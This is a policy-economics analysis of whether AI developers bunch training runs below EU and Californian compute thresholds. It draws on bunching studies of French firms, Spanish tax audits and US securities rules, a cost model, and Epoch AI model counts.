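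Askenazy and colleagues have the better evidence on the spike itself. Firms just below the threshold do not show a matching pattern of declaring too many employees, as they would if the social security records merely contained random errors. Firms that declared 49 also went on to hire about as many people as firms that declared 50 or more. But the rules may still have cost money for firms that followed them. Profits were about €1,100 per employee lower just above the declared threshold, or about €55,000 for a firm of 50, and the cost of works councils and profit-sharing could account for most of the gap. Much of that money went to employees, so the economy lost less than the owners did.

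The 50-employee threshold may also have affected innovation. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, matched patents to the tax returns of 182,347 French firms for 1994 to 2007. Larger firms were more likely to have a patent, but the share of firms with one dipped just below 50 employees. Firms usually patented more when demand grew in their export markets, but the increase was much smaller for firms with 45 to 49 employees. They estimate that the rules reduced total innovation by 5.7%. The effect was confined to minor inventions, and they suggest this is because a firm willing to cross the threshold prefers to land well beyond it.

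These are again declared sizes, so some firms in the 45–49 group were larger than they declared. That makes the position of the dip less certain, but it does not easily explain the weak response to new demand, because larger firms generally responded more strongly.

### Avoiding closer monitoring in Spain

Spain's tax authority has a special unit that monitors firms with more than €6 million in annual revenue. Firms on both sides of the threshold face the same tax rates and filing rules, but the unit has more auditors per firm. An AI developer that crosses a compute threshold takes on new duties, but it also attracts more attention from a regulator, as the Spanish firms do.

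Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015), in *Under the Radar*, studied company accounts from 1995 to 2007, covering more than 80% of registered businesses with revenue between €3 million and €9 million. They found a clear cluster of firms just below €6 million. Reported revenue fell by an average of €94,000, or about 1.6%, across all firms that the threshold could have affected. Many of those firms did not respond to the threshold, and those that did reported between €276,000 and €520,000 less, or 4.6% to 8.7% of their revenue.

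The study compared spending on materials and wages with declared revenue to see whether these firms had really sold less. If they had only held back production, both should have been a smaller share of revenue just below the threshold than just above it, because those firms would have been more productive than their neighbours. Wages were a smaller share, but materials were a larger one. That fits a mixture of hidden sales, exaggerated purchases and undeclared wages, all of which reduce tax. The comparison cannot rule out some real cuts in production, but cuts alone would not explain the larger share spent on materials.

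Bunching was stronger among firms that sell mainly to other businesses, such as heavy manufacturers and wholesalers, than among shops and restaurants. Business customers keep records of their purchases, which auditors can compare with the seller's accounts. Extra auditors are therefore a greater threat to a wholesaler that hides sales than to a restaurant that does. A large training run also leaves records with other companies, including chip suppliers, cloud providers and electricity companies. If a regulator used those records to check developers above a compute threshold, developers with something to hide would have more reason to stay below it.

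Garicano and colleagues treat the French cluster as a sign that regulation holds firms back. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez treat the Spanish cluster as a sign of tax evasion, and they estimate that Spain would gain by extending the stricter monitoring to smaller firms. A cluster of training runs below a compute threshold could likewise support either raising or lowering the threshold, depending on how developers kept their runs below it.

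### Lowering the measured number in the United States

Several American securities rules depend on a company's public float, the market value of the shares held by outside investors. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2022) examined three thresholds, using company filings from 1994 to 2018. Until 2008, small companies with a float below $25 million could publish less detailed reports. Under rules introduced in 2002, companies below $75 million did not need an outside auditor to check their internal financial controls and had longer to file their accounts. Since 2012, newly listed companies below $700 million have had lighter disclosure and audit duties for up to five years.

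Companies bunched below each threshold while its rules applied. They did not bunch there in comparison years before the rules began or after they ended, or at three other values with no legal significance. These comparisons are stronger evidence that the rules caused the bunching than a curve fitted around a gap.

A company slightly above a threshold can reduce its float by paying larger dividends or buying back shares, and then borrow to replace the money. Companies just below the thresholds had more debt and higher payouts. The law measures float at the end of the second quarter of a company's financial year, and these companies were also more likely to release bad news in that quarter, but not in the third. Their investment, total assets and insider shareholdings did not change noticeably.

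These companies did not misreport their float or shrink their business. An AI developer could similarly stay below a compute threshold by distilling a larger model into a smaller one, because the Commission's guidelines don't count the larger model's training compute toward the smaller model's total.

Ewens and colleagues estimated the float of the company for which avoiding the rules was only just worthwhile, because carrying too much debt would cost it as much as complying.

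| Threshold | Float of that company without the rules | Distance above the threshold | Annual cost of complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million | $27 million | 8% | $26,000 |
| $75 million | $94.5 million | 26% | $122,000 |
| $700 million | $838 million | 20% | $713,000 |

The costs are net of any benefit to the company, such as cheaper capital because investors trust its accounts more. They also depend on an estimate from other research of what excess debt costs a company. When the US securities regulator surveyed companies with floats between $75 million and $250 million, the median reported cost of the internal-control rules was $510,000 a year, about four times the figure in the table. Part of the difference arises because the survey did not subtract benefits. Companies may also exaggerate in the hope of lighter rules, and AI developers have the same reason to exaggerate the burden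 of safety duties.

### Carmakers and fuel economy

The US Gas Guzzler Tax of 1978 applies to cars with poor fuel economy ratings and rises in steps. Raising a model's rating from 22.4 to 22.5 miles per gallon, for example, can change the tax on every car of that model. Sallee and Slemrod (2012) found in *Car notches* that carmakers adjusted ratings precisely enough to just qualify for better treatment, both under this tax and under the rules for fuel economy labels. R&D World's report on the research describes an incentive to re-engineer a car slightly.

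A few large companies make most cars, so bunching does not require thousands of decision-makers. But each company sells many models, year after year, and a small design change pays off on every car sold. The tax steps can also direct engineering effort away from the changes that save the most fuel. Raising a car from 22.4 to 22.5 miles per gallon may cut its tax while raising another from 21.0 to 21.1 does not, even though the second change saves slightly more fuel over the same distance.

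### Thresholds with little or no bunching

The $700 million threshold existed before 2012, but it mattered much less. From 2007, companies below it had an extra 15 days to file their reports. Ewens and colleagues found no bunching until Congress added the lighter disclosure and audit duties. Companies could manipulate their float just as easily before that change, so the extra 15 days were probably too small a benefit to make them do so.

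France had another threshold at 10 employees, where firms began to pay social security contributions monthly instead of quarterly and owed a higher training tax. Garicano and colleagues estimated that these rules added almost nothing to the cost of each worker. In most industries they also found no statistically significant fixed cost.

Outside France, size thresholds often barely change the overall distribution of firm sizes. Garicano and colleagues cite research on Italy, Portugal, Sri Lanka and India that found this pattern, although firms grew more slowly just below the threshold. They suggest that this could be due to overlapping rules, uneven enforcement or poor employment data. Aghion and colleagues argue that France is different because inspectors and strong unions enforce the law more strictly. But Askenazy and colleagues searched thousands of pages of French labour inspectorate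 reports and found no sign that inspectors checked firm size, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The French spike may be so sharp because firms' declared headcounts were public and others acted on them, but nobody verified them.

The share of French firms with a works council rose in two steps, at 50 declared employees and again at 51, which suggests that some employers mistakenly thought the duty to have one began at 51. Mistakes like this blur the cluster of firms below a threshold and partly fill the gap above it.

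Adjustment costs can also keep firms in the gap just above a threshold. A company with 45 employees that wants 80 may find it too expensive to hire 35 people at once, so it spends a year or two at sizes where the rules cost more than the extra staff bring in. When Garicano and colleagues added these costs to their model, higher costs left more firms just above 50 employees.

### When to expect bunching, and how AI training compares

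Bunching was strongest where crossing a threshold was costly and firms could closely control the number the threshold applied to. It was also easier to detect where many firms would otherwise have been near the threshold and could regularly reconsider their position. AI training has only some of these features.

The EU's duties above 10^25 FLOP are much heavier than a 15-day change in a filing deadline. They are closer to the American rules on internal controls, which did lead to bunching. A small developer has less reason to stay below California's threshold, because it would face only the lighter duties. Whether either set of duties outweighs the value of a larger model depends on the developer. Staying below the threshold also offers less protection in the EU than it did in France. A French firm that really had 49 employees was outside the rules, whereas the Commission can bring a model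 trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP under the EU's duties by designating it.

Developers have good control over training compute. They choose the size of the model and the amount of data in advance, and they can stop a run at almost any point. They resemble carmakers in this respect more than listed companies, whose float changes with the share price every day. But later training adds to the total, and a developer may not know how much it will need. A developer that expects fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to add between 10% and 30% to its pre-training compute must keep pre-training below 10^25 / 1.3, or about 7.7 × 10^24, to be sure of staying below 10^25. If the later stages then add only 10%, the total is about 8.5 × 10^24. American companies also aimed lower than necessary in case their share price rose, which spread their cluster out. A cluster of AI models would probably be spread out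 too, which would make it harder to distinguish from an ordinary group of mid-sized runs.

A developer can skip the sizes just above the threshold, which a growing French employer has to pass through. It can train one model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the next with 5 × 10^25. If the duties matter to developers at all, runs of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP should therefore be rare, because a developer could either trim such a run slightly to avoid the duties or accept them and train a much better model.

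The greatest difficulty is the small number of runs near the threshold. Firms in these studies moved only a short way, apart from some of the French firms that misreported. The largest move in the American estimates was 26%. If AI developers moved equally far, the threshold would affect only runs planned between 1 × 10^25 and 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP. This range is narrow because training runs differ in size by factors of ten. If 20 planned models were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, only about two would fall within it. In France, by contrast, about 550 firms grew past 49 employees in an average year.

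With two models, no statistical method could distinguish bunching from chance. The range would be wider if avoiding the duties saved a developer a lot and using less compute did it little harm, but there would still be far fewer cases than in any of these studies. Because there are so few developers, a regulator can investigate each of them. A planning document showing that a developer chose a run's size because of the threshold would be better evidence than any count of models.

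AI developers also decide less often whether to stay below a threshold. A French employer can reconsider with every new hire, and 12% of firms with 49 employees still had 49 a year later, while 4% of firms with 47 employees and 2% of those with 52 stayed the same size. Developers start their largest training runs much less often, and each may be several times larger than the last. A developer might therefore be close to a given threshold for only one generation of models, and staying below it would mean giving up more with each generation.

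Under California's law, a company that has begun a run above 10^26 operations is a frontier developer from then on, so it gains less by keeping its next model below the threshold. Companies that lose their special status by crossing the American $700 million threshold also cannot get it back, yet companies still bunched below it. This suggests that California's threshold could influence developers that have not yet crossed it but would have less effect on those that have. In the EU, the duties apply to each model, so developers choose again with every new model whether to stay below the threshold.

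Whether developers would cut compute or only misreport it depends largely on how likely they are to be caught. The Commission relies on companies' own figures, as French unions did. But a false figure is riskier for an AI provider, because an employee could expose it and the Commission could then fine the company. Developers close to the threshold would probably choose the lowest estimate within the permitted margin before reporting a false one.

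Compute also differs from most of these measures because it is an input to developing a model, not a property of the model. To qualify for a lower tax at a fuel economy threshold, a carmaker has to sell a slightly more efficient car, which is what the tax is meant to encourage. But a developer can get below a compute threshold without releasing a less dangerous model, by making up for the missing compute with better data or training methods, much as French firms near 50 employees used more equipment and longer hours in place of extra staff.

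Compute thresholds could therefore encourage innovation, unlike the French threshold. A French firm with 49 employees had reason to avoid inventions that would force it to hire. A developer just below a compute threshold would have an extra reason to look for more efficient training methods, since they would let it build a more capable model without crossing the threshold.

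## Which developers gain by staying under a compute threshold

A developer planning a training run above a compute threshold can accept the extra duties or shrink the run to stay below it. Shrinking the run is worthwhile if the duties would cost the developer more than having a weaker model. A short calculation suggests that this is true only for runs planned slightly above the threshold, and published cost estimates give a rough idea of how far above they can be.

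### A model of the choice

Suppose a model trained with C operations is worth A ln C to its developer, where ln is the natural logarithm and A is a sum of money that differs between developers. Every doubling of compute then adds the same value, about 0.69 × A. Returns diminish, because doubling a run of 10^25 FLOP takes ten times as much extra compute as doubling one of 10^24. If each operation costs p, the developer's net gain is

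A ln C − pC

One more operation adds A/C in value and p in cost. The developer enlarges the run until the two are equal, so its preferred size is

C0 = A / p

Now suppose the threshold is T and the developer would prefer (1 + x)T. Cutting back to T saves pxT in compute but gives up A ln(1 + x) in value. Since A equals p(1 + x)T, the net loss is

loss = pT × [(1 + x) ln(1 + x) − x]

The developer gains by staying at T if this loss is smaller than K, the cost of complying with the duties above the threshold.

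The table applies the formula to the EU's threshold, at an illustrative price of $10 million per 10^25 FLOP.

| Preferred run (FLOP) | Value given up | Compute saved | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × 10^25 | $1.05 million | $1 million | $0.05 million |
| 1.5 × 10^25 | $6.1 million | $5 million | $1.1 million |
| 1.7 × 10^25 | $9.0 million | $7 million | $2.0 million |
| 2 × 10^25 | $13.9 million | $10 million | $3.9 million |
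| 10 × 10^25 | $230 million | $90 million | $140 million |

If compliance costs $2 million, developers that want to use between 1 and about 1.7 times the threshold compute cut back to stay under it, and everyone else trains as planned. A developer that wants to use ten times the threshold would save $2 million by staying under it but give up $140 million.

A developer whose planned run is just above the threshold loses little by cutting back to it, because the last operations in a run are worth barely more than they cost. For small x, the loss is roughly pT × x²/2, so doubling the cut about quadruples the loss. Even a low compliance cost K therefore leads some developers to cut back, but K has to rise about fourfold to double the range of planned run sizes for which they do so.

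At California's threshold of 10^26, with the same price and the same K, the range shrinks to between 1 and about 1.2 times the threshold, because trimming a run by a given percentage gives up ten times as much compute as it does at 10^25, while the saving is still $2 million.

If 20 planned AI models were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, about five would fall in the EU range. The economic model predicts that no developer trains between 1 and 1.7 times the threshold. In practice, frictions would leave some runs there, just as they left some Pakistani taxpayers in income ranges where earning less would have raised their after-tax income.

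### What compute and compliance cost

Published prices for 10^25 FLOP range from a little below the illustrative figure to well above it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) gives $7 million, assuming an H100 chip costs $1.80 an hour, which it calls optimistic. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated $7 million to $10 million, according to *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a law firm briefing by Harned. The price works out to $10 million in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) and $34 million in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026).

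In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that chips cost $1.50 to $3.00 an hour and achieve 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pre-training. Under those assumptions, 10^25 FLOP would cost between $12 million and $56 million, or about $25 million at the midpoints of both ranges.

Small developers can pay far more per FLOP. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model that took 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP and cost about €500,000 to train on older A100 chips, which ran at about a fifth of their peak speed. At that rate, reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cost about €88 million. The developers checked their total against this threshold and found it was about 175 times smaller.

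Chip time for the final run is only part of what a model costs. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, attribute 29% to 49% of the development cost of four well-known models to research staff. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 10% of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024, and, over later periods, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. The cost of staff and experiments doesn't affect a developer's choice of run size if it would pay for them anyway. But if a larger run requires proportionally more experiments, enlarging it could cost four to ten times as much as the extra chip time alone, and a narrower range of developers would cut back to stay under the threshold.

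Evidence on K is thinner. The most relevant estimate is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which the non-profit wrote while negotiators were still settling the Act. It puts compliance at about €980,000 for a model at 10^25 FLOP:

- €483,000 for internal evaluations, by five extra staff working for four months at San Francisco salaries
- €138,000 for external evaluations
- €360,000 for technical documentation and a quality management system

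At 10^26 FLOP the total rises to about €1.4 million.

The Future Society estimated the cost of complying with a European Parliament draft that was stricter than the final Act, and described the result as an upper bound. The estimate could still be too low for some developers because it leaves out the cost of securing a model against theft. The final Act requires this protection, which could be expensive for a company with weak security.

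The next table shows the largest run that a developer would otherwise prefer but would cut back to the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It gives run sizes as multiples of that threshold and treats a euro as roughly a dollar.

| Price of 10^25 FLOP | K = $1 million | K = $2 million | K = $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7 million | 1.58 | 1.85 | 2.42 |
| $10 million | 1.48 | 1.70 | 2.16 |
| $25 million | 1.30 | 1.43 | 1.70 |
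| $56 million | 1.19 | 1.28 | 1.45 |

With The Future Society's compliance cost and Denain and Wu's prices, the range ends somewhere between 1.2 and 1.4 times the threshold. Among American companies that lowered their public float, the one that came down the furthest started at a similar level, 26% above a threshold.

The American AI laws take less work to comply with. Before President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the Commerce Department proposed detailed reporting rules for runs above 10^26 operations. In its Federal Register notice (2024), the department estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year for all companies together, and no more than 15 companies were above the thresholds for models or computing clusters. The industry association CCIA (2024) replied that this came to 333 hours per company, which "vastly underestimates" the work involved, but it gave no estimate of its own.

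In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, an American Enterprise Institute (AEI) article, Rinehart (2025) instead asked three language models to estimate the hours. Their estimates for the first year ranged from 280 to 1,140. He also cites an estimate of $570,000 to $815,500 a year from the head of a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency. AEI's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* used the same method for the RAISE Act and got 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year.

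Answers from language models are weak evidence, but even the highest implies that the threshold would affect only a narrow range of planned runs. At $100 an hour, roughly the wage for lawyers in one of the official assessments that Rinehart discusses, complying with the RAISE Act would cost between $107,000 and $281,000. If a run of 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million, only developers planning to exceed the threshold by less than 5% to 8% would cut back. The cryptocurrency executive's top figure would extend the range to 13%.

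*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites estimates that compliance with the AI Act could account for as much as 17% of the cost of an AI system, or €400,000 for some types. These estimates cover AI systems in general, not the duties for models above 10^25 FLOP, so they are a poor guide to K.

### When value rises more steeply

The logarithm is an assumption, and bigger models may be worth more than it implies. Ability might jump suddenly with scale, as it did in arithmetic during GPT-3's development. Suppose that models above 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP can do something worth an extra $5 million to the developer. A developer planning a run beyond that point would lose the $5 million by cutting back to save $2 million in compliance costs. The range of planned runs worth cutting back would then end at 1.2 times the threshold instead of 1.7. Competition can also narrow the range if customers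 mostly want the best model available.

Value could also rise smoothly but faster than the logarithm of compute, for example with its square root. Suppose one more operation at the threshold is worth 1.5 times what it costs a developer. If value rises with the logarithm, the developer wants to use 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and loses $1.1 million by cutting back to the threshold, so it would cut back to save $2 million. If value rises with the square root, returns diminish more slowly. The developer then wants 2.25 × 10^25 FLOP and would lose $2.5 million by cutting back, which is more than it would save.

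But if value grows with the square root of compute, a developer that still wants 1.5 × 10^25 operations loses only about $0.5 million by cutting back to the threshold. The value of an extra operation changes little between the threshold and the developer's preferred size, so the operations it gives up would have been worth only slightly more than they cost. The range therefore widens to about 2.1 times the threshold. Faster growth in value makes a given developer less likely to stay below the threshold, because it will want a much larger model, but developers that still prefer a size near the threshold lose less by staying below it.

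A shortage of chips also raises the cost of compute. A developer that can't get enough chips should value them at what they would earn in its other work, which may be well above the rental price. If they are worth three times the rental price, the effective price is $30 million per 10^25 FLOP, and a K of $2 million affects only developers that want to use up to about 1.4 times the threshold compute.

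The companies that build the most advanced models are far outside any of these ranges. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites estimates that training programmes for this year's frontier models cost hundreds of millions of dollars each, and projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027. A $300 million final run at $10 million per 10^25 FLOP would be 30 times the EU's threshold. Cutting it back to that threshold would cost the developer about $730 million, and cutting it back to California's would cost $130 million.

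### Who saves less by staying below

In the model, a developer that stays below the threshold avoids all of K. Many developers would avoid only part of it because they already comply for another AI model. *Frontier AI regulations*, a reference document from the AI evaluation group METR, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the companies that signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which sets out one way to meet the Act's upper-tier duties. These companies have already paid for staff, procedures and security, so another AI model mainly adds evaluations and paperwork. Without The Future Society's €360,000 for documentation and quality management, K falls to about €620,000. At $10 million per 10^25 FLOP, the range then ends at 1.37 times the threshold instead of 1.48.

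The saving is even smaller in California, where a frontier developer keeps that status even if its next model stays below the threshold. The company must still maintain its other arrangements, and it mainly saves the cost of the transparency report required for each new frontier model. The law firm ZwillGen notes that a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model also requires a report.

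The Californian and New York laws have the same scope, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), so a developer that crosses 10^26 comes under both at once. Much of the work for one law should serve for the other, so this does not double K. New York also dropped an earlier rule that defined a "large" developer by compute and now uses California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Smaller companies therefore have little reason to avoid 10^26 in either state.

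The European Commission can designate a model that is below the threshold. If the probability of designation is q, staying below saves only (1 − q)K on average. With K at $2 million and a price of $10 million, a 50% chance of designation lowers the top of the range from 1.7 to about 1.5 times the threshold, and a 90% chance lowers it to 1.2. A developer that cuts back and is then designated is worst off, because it has a weaker model and still has all of the duties.

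The chance of being examined while under the threshold probably differs between developers. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that, in practice, the EU's rules will probably rely on a small group of leading models that the authorities already know about, and raises the question of how the AI Office will divide its limited staff. A well-known laboratory could expect the office to examine a strong model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, whereas a less prominent company might escape notice.

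Staying below the threshold also costs more if a developer leaves a margin for later training. A developer that prefers 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP but ends up at 8.5 × 10^24 loses about $2.0 million, instead of $1.1 million without the margin, which cancels the saving. Developers that prefer slightly less than 10^25 FLOP have a similar problem, since they must either plan a smaller run or risk crossing the threshold by accident.

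### Who saves more

For some developers, K is much more than the cost of staff and paperwork. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists powers the European Commission now has to request information, demand access to a model or order a recall. The Commission can also impose fines of up to 3% of turnover, which is $150 million for a company with a turnover of $5 billion. If crossing the threshold made such a fine two percentage points more likely, it would add $3 million to K. Together with $2 million in ordinary compliance costs, that would extend the range to 2.2 times the threshold at a price of $10 million.

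A delayed launch could have a similar effect. If the extra evaluations held up a model for a month in which it would have earned $5 million, K would be $7 million and the range would end at 2.4 times the threshold. But a developer can also train the larger model and keep it out of the EU, so K cannot exceed what the European market is worth to it. A company with few European customers may prefer this option.

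California's law adds much less legal risk than the vetoed SB 1047 would have. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law caps penalties at $1 million per violation, whereas SB 1047 would have allowed up to 10% of a model's compute cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a run with $100 million in compute costs, those maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million.

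Reputation could increase or reduce K. Some customers may be wary of a model that the law classes as a systemic risk, and publishing an incident report can embarrass a company. Other customers may take the classification as a sign that the model is among the most advanced, so a developer that wants to be seen as a serious competitor to the leading laboratories might be glad to cross the threshold.

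A company has the strongest incentive to stay below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP if it has never crossed it, sells mainly in Europe, would have to build its safety and security work from scratch, and wants a model that needs only slightly more compute than the threshold.

### Replacing training compute

A developer that stays below a threshold can try to recover some of the lost capability in other ways, but some common methods save less than they seem to.

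Training a smaller model for longer does not in itself reduce compute. Halving the number of parameters and doubling the number of tokens leaves 6 × N × D unchanged. Scaling laws imply a best balance between the two for any amount of compute, and a model with fewer parameters than this will be somewhat less capable but cost less to run. It will also need more text, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites an estimate that language models will have used all public human-written text between 2026 and 2032.

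A developer that had planned to train a small model on a very large number of tokens could instead train a larger model on fewer tokens. It could reach similar capability with less training compute, but each answer would cost more to generate.

Distillation can save much more compute if a suitable parent model already exists, because the EU's total leaves out the parent's training. Harned doubts that this would reliably avoid the Act's upper tier, since regulators can also identify high-impact capabilities from benchmarks and other evidence. Training a parent of 10^26 FLOP costs about $100 million, so a company with no other use for the parent would spend far more than the $2 million compliance cost it was trying to avoid. In California, training that parent would by itself make the company a frontier developer.

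A developer can avoid the cost of training a parent model by distilling someone else's. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose. A company that does this depends on a competitor's model and risks a dispute with its owner.

A developer can also substitute compute at the time of use for training compute, by having the model reason at greater length or generate several answers and select the best. This compute doesn't add to the training total, but the developer pays for it with every request. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters writes 10,000 tokens per answer instead of 1,000. The extra 9,000 tokens take about 1.8 × 10^15 FLOP, or about 0.2 cents at the illustrative price. If the developer saved $5 million by cutting its training run from 1.5 × 10^25 to 10^25 FLOP, the longer answers would cancel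 that saving after about 2.8 billion requests, which is four weeks for a service with 100 million requests a day. The real cost would be higher, because chips usually run less efficiently when generating text than in training. This substitute suits a specialised product with few users who will pay more for each answer.

Developers can also combine several models. Harned cites an experiment in which six openly available language models, each trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, together outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4o on a test of written answers. He considers it unclear how the thresholds would apply to such a combination. A developer who does this has to run several models for each answer and relies on other companies to keep releasing good ones.

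Many improvements do not favour smaller models at all. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that techniques applied after pre-training can improve a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. But a developer can usually apply them to a large model too. If a technique is equivalent to multiplying compute by five at any size, the value of a run becomes

A ln(5C) = A ln 5 + A ln C

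The technique adds A ln 5 whether or not the developer cuts compute to stay below the threshold, so it does not change the loss from cutting back. A technique makes staying below the threshold more attractive only if it helps small models more than large ones, or if the developer would not have used it on a larger run.

### The dispute over the incentive

*The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from the research arm of the language model developer Cohere, warns that developers might game compute thresholds by restricting training compute and improving performance in other ways. As evidence that this is feasible, it cites small models that outperform much larger ones, such as Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which outperforms the older Falcon with 180 billion. The paper suggests that developers might also limit the share of biological data they train a model on, to avoid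 the lower threshold that Executive Order 14110 set for biological models. Cohere has a commercial interest in how governments regulate models, and the paper does not estimate how much a developer would gain.

*Training Compute Thresholds* takes nearly the opposite view and lists resistance to circumvention among the advantages of using compute. With a given method, a developer who uses less compute gets a less capable and therefore less risky model. The paper treats better algorithms as ordinary progress, not evasion. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* mostly agrees, but warns that companies might find "creative ways" to account for their compute.

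The comparison between Llama 3 and Falcon doesn't settle this disagreement. It shows that a newer model can beat an older one with more parameters, but Meta could have used the same improvements in a larger model, and did so in Llama 3.1 405B. Cohere's argument would be stronger if developers could, at little cost, replace compute in a smaller model with methods that would have added little to a larger one. Distillation from an existing parent model comes closest to this.

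The Future Society calls the cost of compliance negligible. It estimates that cost at €980,000, or 0.42% of the €234 million it thinks a company must invest to build a model at 10^25 FLOP. It recommended stricter duties for models at 10^24 FLOP too, where compliance would cost 1.34% of the investment.

But most of the €234 million is for chips and other hardware that a company can reuse for later models. Renting the chips for a single run would cost $10 million, and the same compliance cost is about 10% of that. Even if 10^25 FLOP did cost €234 million, and compliance were a small share of the total, developers planning to exceed the threshold by less than about 9% would still gain by cutting back. The Future Society's figures support its claim that compliance would not stop companies from building advanced models, but they don't rule out bunching.

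Rinehart and CCIA argue that official estimates of compliance costs are too low. If they are right, more developers have a reason to stay below the threshold, but the number grows slowly because the range of run sizes worth cutting back widens only with about the square root of the compliance cost. If a run at the threshold costs $25 million, raising the compliance cost from $1 million to $5 million moves the top of that range from 1.3 to 1.7 times the threshold. Compliance would have to cost about $350 million before a developer that wanted ten times the threshold would gain by cutting back.

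## Whether AI training runs cluster below the thresholds

To test for bunching among AI models, a researcher needs a list of training runs with their dates and compute. Epoch AI keeps a public database of more than 3,700 models, but many of its compute figures for leading models are estimates by outsiders. Epoch and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, have used the database to count the models above each threshold and forecast how many more will exceed it. Those studies show how much data a test for bunching would have, though they do not look for a surplus just below a threshold.

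### Counting the models above each threshold

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It searched recent releases from companies with enough chips for large runs, high scorers on benchmarks, and the most-downloaded large models on the sharing platform Hugging Face. It counted a model and its fine-tuned variants as one model. Another 22 models were probably below 10^25 FLOP, but Epoch could not rule out that they were above it.

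Epoch gave numerical estimates for 25 of the 33 models. The first three rows of the table each cover a doubling of compute, so they are equally wide on a logarithmic scale.

| Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Models |
|---|---|
| 1–2 × 10^25 | 9 |
| 2–4 × 10^25 | 10 |
| 4–8 × 10^25 | 4 |
| 8–10 × 10^25 | 0 |
| More than 10^26 | 2 |
| No figure, but probably above 10^25 | 8 |

Six models, including Mistral Large and Huawei's Pangu Ultra, are between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Bunching below the EU's threshold should leave fewer models just above it. But Epoch compiled the list before the EU's duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, so the six models mainly show what this range looked like beforehand. One of them, Inflection-2, is also an example of the tendency to favor round numbers. Its developer announced a figure of 10^25 FLOP in November 2023, shortly before EU negotiators agreed on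 the same number.

The two models above 10^26 are xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch calls the Opus figure speculative and thinks the true value is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so Opus 4 may have been below California's threshold.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports that Epoch had found 24 models above 10^25 by the end of 2024 and about 30 by April 2025. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 2026* (2026), a brief for compliance teams, later described a surge in Epoch's count from 12 such models on 20 April 2026 to more than 30 on 2 May. The 12 must be a mistake or a count of something narrower, such as well-documented models. Epoch rated only nine of its 33 entries as high-precision. Epoch had already counted about 30 models a year earlier, so the figure of more than 30 is not evidence that many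 developers crossed the threshold in spring 2026.

The number of models above 10^26 has probably grown since the list appeared. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027. It projected about 10 if investment stalled and 80 if it boomed.

### The GovAI forecast

Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will have been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. They forecast 45 to 148 models above 10^26 FLOP, with a median of 81. Each range covers 90% of 1,000 simulations.

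They start from the total compute that all AI work will use, which they assume grows about 4.1 times a year. This rate is a weighted average of 3.4, from another forecast, and 6.3, from Epoch's data for 2017 to 2023, with the lower rate weighted three times as heavily. They assign 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The largest run of each year takes between 5% and 50% of that training compute. They then divide the training compute among size classes and draw models at random from each class until the compute assigned to it is used up.

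The division of compute among size classes implies a distribution of run sizes, which a researcher studying bunching could use as the curve expected without a threshold. In the historical data, each class of runs used between 8 and 12.6 times as much compute as the class of runs a tenth the size. At a ratio of exactly 10, both classes would contain the same number of runs, so the forecast assumes a nearly flat distribution on a logarithmic scale. Actual counts have fallen faster as run size increases. For 2023, the dataset has 35 models between 10^23 and 10^24, 15 between 10^24 and 10^25, and 4 above 10^25.

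Kumar and Manning fitted the model to data from before the duties applied, so a count below their forecast could suggest that developers were avoiding the thresholds. They note that the rules could make it less attractive to release a model above a threshold. But their forecast for the end of 2026 ranges from 51 to 119 models above 10^25 FLOP, with a median of 77. Avoidance would have to remove about a third of the median number of models before the count fell below that range, and slower growth in chip supply could have the same effect.

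### Comparing the periods before and after each rule

A better test would compare the number of runs just below each threshold with the number just above it, and repeat the comparison whenever the rules changed.

| Period | Duties above 10^25 | Further duties above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 30 October 2023 | None | None |
| 30 October 2023 to 20 January 2025 | None yet, though EU negotiators agreed on the figure in December 2023 | Reports to the US government |
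| 20 January to 2 August 2025 | None yet | None |
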